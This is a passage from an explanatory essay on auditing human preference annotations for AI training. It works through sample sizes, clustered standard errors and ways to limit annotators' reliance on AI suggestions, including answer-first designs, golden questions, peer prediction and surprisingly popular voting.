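n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.685 × 0.315 + 0.58 × 0.42) / (0.685 − 0.58)² ≈ 327

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more exact formula gives 330. With two labels per pair, the audit needs 1,320 labels in total.

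An audit of this size can show that the suggestion has an effect, but can measure it only roughly. If the observed difference is 10.5 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 18 points. If annotators are right 70% of the time in both groups, five of them could be equivalent to between 1.9 and 3.8 independent annotators.

Comparing labels with the saved suggestions is much more efficient. An annotator who works alone matches the suggestion on 58% of pairs, and one who follows it half the time matches it on 79%. The developer can detect this difference with about 75 pairs per group, each labeled only once.

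| How often annotators follow the suggestion | Pairs per group, comparing agreement | Pairs per group, comparing matches with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 330 | 75 |
| Three times in ten | 2,600 | 225 |
| One time in five | 13,500 | 520 |

Agreement between annotators is a weak test of whether they follow a suggestion, because the effect on agreement shrinks with the square of the rate at which they follow it. The share of answers that match the suggestion also gives a direct estimate of this rate. Annotators working alone fail to match the suggestion on 42% of pairs, and showing it to them cuts this by 21 points, or half, so they follow it an estimated 50% of the time. Agreement is still the better measure when the influence does not recommend a particular answer, as with a new layout or guideline.

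### Why the audit needs trusted labels

The audit estimates the average effect of showing the suggestion, but a large effect can be good or bad. In the earlier calculations, suggestions that were right 70% of the time and suggestions that were right 90% of the time both raised agreement, but only the 90% suggestions made the majority vote of five annotators more accurate.

A developer also cannot assume that people follow advice only when it is good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates alone and then with AI advice. Their final estimates gave the advice about half the weight on average, and shifted toward it whether it would improve or worsen their original estimate.

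To find out whether influence made the labels more accurate, the developer needs trusted labels from people who did not see the suggestions. In the worked example, majority accuracy falls from 83.7% to 75.2%. Detecting that fall takes about 350 pairs per group, each with a trusted label and five annotators. With one annotator per pair, no sample would be large enough to detect the harm, because each annotator is right 70% of the time with or without the suggestion. The developer would instead have to check whether the errors now fall on one kind of pair, such as those with long answers.

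### Clustered standard errors

These sample sizes are valid only if every result is independent, but one annotator usually labels many pairs. Suppose 40 annotators label 50 pairs each, and the developer wants to know how often they choose the longer answer. Half of them choose it 60% of the time and the other half 40%, so the average is 50%. The standard error for 2,000 independent labels is 1.1 percentage points, but this is too small here because a different group of 40 people might include more who like long answers.

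Let eᵢ be the difference between label i, scored as 1 or 0, and the overall average, and let N be the number of labels. The usual formula squares each difference separately, while the clustered formula first adds up each annotator's differences:

Usual: SE² = (1/N²) × Σᵢ eᵢ²

Clustered by annotator: SE² = (1/N²) × Σ_annotators (sum of that annotator's eᵢ)²

An annotator's careless slips tend to cancel in the inner sum, but a consistent taste for long answers accumulates across their labels. In this example, the clustered standard error is about 1.9 points. If several people label the same pairs, the analyst should also cluster by pair. The method works poorly with few annotators because it relies on the variation between them.

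Clustering cannot detect an error common to everyone. Suppose a new layout makes every annotator 10 points more likely to choose the longer answer. The average rises from 50% to 60%, but each annotator differs from it by as much as before, so the standard error stays at about 1.9 points. The developer would report a preference for long answers of 56% to 64%, even though annotators would have no such preference without the layout. Only a comparison with people who did not use that layout would reveal the shift.

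### Recording an answer before showing advice

One way to reduce the influence of advice is to have annotators record an answer before they see it. The advice on a pair then cannot affect their first answer for that pair, and the developer can keep the first answers even if the revised ones are worse.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this method and two other ways of interrupting automatic acceptance: a 30-second wait and a button that people had to click to see the advice. The 199 Mechanical Turk participants in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

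| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Three interrupting designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The interruptions reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not remove it, and overall accuracy hardly changed. People also found these interfaces more complex. The main results pool the three designs, so they don't show the effect of answering first alone, though the designs did not differ significantly from one another.

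*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the isolated effect of answering before seeing the AI's output, with 19 veterinary radiologists who checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. Matching was easy because most findings were absent. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

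Radiologists agreed more when they saw the AI's output immediately than when they answered before seeing it, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.55 versus 0.49. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. Answering first took no measurable extra time, but radiologists who did so found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgments. The AI was right 94% of the time, so by ignoring it they probably missed some chances to correct mistakes.

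Answering first and similar interruptions don't always reduce influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who tend to enjoy effortful thinking less.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary annotation work at Duolingo, a language-learning company, where annotators judged what a sentence implied about its speaker, such as age or diet, before anyone considered an AI's label for it. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the two labels differed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. But GPT-4o had already helped the experts identify patterns for the written guidelines. An AI can therefore influence every annotator through the guidelines even if nobody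 sees its labels.

For preference pairs, clicking twice should add only modest effort, because reading two long answers takes more effort than the clicks. Jain and colleagues found that showing evidence without a verdict can also prevent overreliance. In the same study, sending people only the cases where the AI had low confidence raised accuracy, but this approach leaves the AI's rating in place for all other cases.

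### Giving annotators different influences

A developer can also vary what annotators see so they don't all make the same mistakes. The simplest way is to shuffle the order of the answers separately for each annotator. In the earlier example of a layout that favors the right-hand answer, this brought the majority's accuracy back up from 81.2% to 83.7%.

Giving annotators suggestions from different AI models should help too, but less than the number of models implies, because the models share some errors. Suppose each of five annotators follows a different model's suggestion half the time, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found between model families on one dataset. The correlation between annotators' errors is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.10, and the five are worth 3.6 independent annotators, compared with 2.5 if they shared one suggestion and five if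 the suggestions were independent. The developer also has to pay for several models, and a weak model's errors may do more harm than its added variety does good.

Drawing annotators from separate pools also reduces dependence. Six annotators from one pool, whose errors have a correlation of 0.25, are equivalent to 2.7 independent annotators. With the same correlation within each pool, two pools of three are equivalent to 4 and three pools of two to 4.8, provided that errors are independent between pools. They will not be independent if the vendors supplying the pools all use the same guidelines or hire the same people.

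The evidence for using separate annotator pools is mostly indirect. Jha found that crowdworkers and experts sometimes gave different labels even when each group was unanimous, which suggests that mixing them would expose some errors that one group shares. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers are especially open to AI suggestions, but did not test whether experts are less so. Recruiting and training several pools costs more, and one pool may be less accurate than another. Separating raters also helps developers compare interfaces. Jain and colleagues gave each of their ten groups different raters, so nobody carried habits from one form of assistance to another.

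### Golden questions and peer scores

Developers also use bonuses to encourage careful work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying a bonus to annotators who pass a test of golden questions, which are pairs with known answers hidden among ordinary ones. The answers must be nearly certain, because if careful people would split evenly on a pair, a wrong choice doesn't indicate carelessness. The questions must also look like ordinary pairs, or annotators might concentrate only when they recognize them. The team recommends a few dozen to a hundred questions, since annotators can find ways to cheat a small set.

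The team chooses golden questions by taking the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of six preference datasets, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, those who answered every golden question correctly were more accurate on the other pairs than those who missed at least one. This gap was larger than the gap between people who passed and failed obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option.

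Golden questions can identify careless annotators but can fail to detect errors that annotators share. If the reward model learned from annotators who like confident answers, some golden questions may have the confident answer as the key. Annotators with the same bias would earn the bonus, and others might lose it.

Annotators who follow suggestions can even score higher on golden questions. Suppose an annotator working alone gets 95% of easy pairs right. If the interface shows a correct suggestion and the annotator follows it half the time, accuracy rises to 97.5%. If the suggestion is wrong, accuracy falls to 47.5%. A developer should therefore include some golden questions with deliberately wrong suggestions.

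*Users as Annotators* (2025) instead proposes checking whether people prefer answers from a model known to be stronger. This requires no answer key, but it penalizes anyone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style.

Another approach, called peer prediction, needs no known answers. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) describe it as scoring people by how their answers correlate with those of their peers, and they design a version meant to make honesty the best strategy. But if annotators all see the same suggestion on the screen, one who expects others to follow it can raise that correlation by following it too. Paying annotators by this score could then encourage the dependence the developer wants to prevent.

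### Repeating pairs to check consistency

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues recommend showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they give the same label. Suppose an annotator pays attention to a fraction η of pairs and otherwise guesses. Even an attentive annotator may be unsure, and a number δ allows for this by treating that fraction of repeat labels as guesses. The probability that the two labels match is:

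½ + η × (1 − δ) / 2

When δ is 10%, an annotator who pays attention 90% of the time gives matching labels on 90.5% of repeated pairs, and one who pays attention 60% of the time does so on 77%. The developer doesn't need correct answers or experts to measure this. By contrast, the team estimates that expert checking would take 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of four datasets, because so many of the choices are close.

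Checking whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item twice easily misses errors they share. Someone who always chooses the longer answer, or always accepts the same suggestion, gets a perfect score without reading anything. Hiding the suggestion the second time would expose people who depend on it, providing a small audit of each annotator.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the conclusions drawn about people's views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators in the PluriHarms dataset rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators may have been careless, but the remaining ones could still share an error.

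### The surprisingly popular answer

The methods above change how annotators work or select among them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, also ask each person to predict how other people will answer. Their method then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it is in the minority.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% if it were yes. People who know these figures but are unsure of the answer will predict somewhere between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, lower than predicted, so the method correctly selects "no".

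*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that a vote count alone is not enough, because the analyst also needs to know how people would have voted if the truth were different. People's predictions of their peers' votes supply some of that information.

The shared-suggestion example has the same structure. In a large group, 85% of annotators choose the suggested answer when it is right and 65% when it is wrong, so a majority vote always accepts the suggestion and is right only on the 70% of pairs where the suggestion is right. If annotators understood how the suggestion affects the group, they would predict a share between 65% and 85%, and an actual share of 65% would then be evidence that the suggestion was wrong. With 100 annotators and an average prediction of 75%, the method would be right about 99% of the time. With five annotators,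 it could be right at most 75.6% of the time, because so few votes cannot reliably distinguish 65% from 85%.

The method depends on people knowing how others would vote. If annotators do not realize how strongly the suggestion influences their colleagues, they might predict that only 60% will choose it. The actual share would then exceed the prediction in both cases, so the method would always accept the suggestion. It also fails if everyone has the same misleading evidence and nobody suspects a problem.

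Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions, some of which went to dermatologists or art professionals. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge questions on Mechanical Turk. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings, and the extended version outperformed conventional voting rules. It could suit projects in which annotators rank several answers at once.

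The closest test on preference data used language models instead of people. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, estimated each model's predictions from how the models' answers usually relate to one another. They prove that, in their setting, the right answer's average lead is no larger under the original method than under majority voting. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in people. Their modified methods outperformed majority voting on several benchmarks, including UltraFeedback. The main proofs assume conditional independence, although an extension relaxes this assumption.

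No comparable test of the original method with human preference annotators seems to exist. The method would make sense only for pairs with a correct answer. If 60% of users prefer the shorter answer but people expect 70% to prefer it, the method would pick the longer answer because it is surprisingly popular, even though most users prefer the shorter one.

### Discussion after blind labels

Annotators who discuss their answers give up independence so that they can share what they know. Suppose one answer contains a false date, and each of five annotators has a 30% chance of noticing it. Those who miss it choose the wrong answer. The majority is right 16% of the time if they work alone, but the group is right 83% of the time if anyone who notices the mistake can convince the others by showing them a source.

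When nobody can prove their case, deferring to one annotator can make the group less accurate. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and all defer to the most confident one, who is no more accurate than the rest, the accuracy of their majority vote falls from 83.7% to 70%.

There is little direct evidence that discussion improves preference labels. The closest experimental support for sharing judgments comes from Becker, Brackbill and Centola's study, in which seeing other people's estimates made group averages more accurate in decentralized networks. But participants exchanged numbers, not arguments, and they estimated quantities instead of choosing between answers.

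Discussion is probably more useful for some pairs than others. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* examined when people prefer consulting a small discussion group to consulting a crowd who answer separately. The researchers expected people to choose the crowd for questions about what most people like, and the discussion group for reasoning problems that few can solve alone. The study looked at which adviser people choose, so it does not show which is more accurate. But the distinction fits preference data, where annotators can explain to one another why a date is false but may have nothing similar to explain about tone.

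High agreement after a discussion does not show whether annotators learned to apply the categories correctly or just adopted the same interpretation. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers discussed over several rounds how to identify the human values in Anthropic's preference data. They then coded the same 200 items separately and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, which either explanation could account for.

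Recording blind labels before annotators discuss a pair makes it possible to check whether discussion improves accuracy. If there are only two possible answers and the majority switches after discussion, either the blind verdict or the discussed one must be wrong. Trusted labels for a random sample of these pairs would show which is right more often. The blind labels also preserve the original range of opinion on questions of taste. If the developer trains on the discussed verdict, it should count as one label, not five, because the five annotators reached it together.
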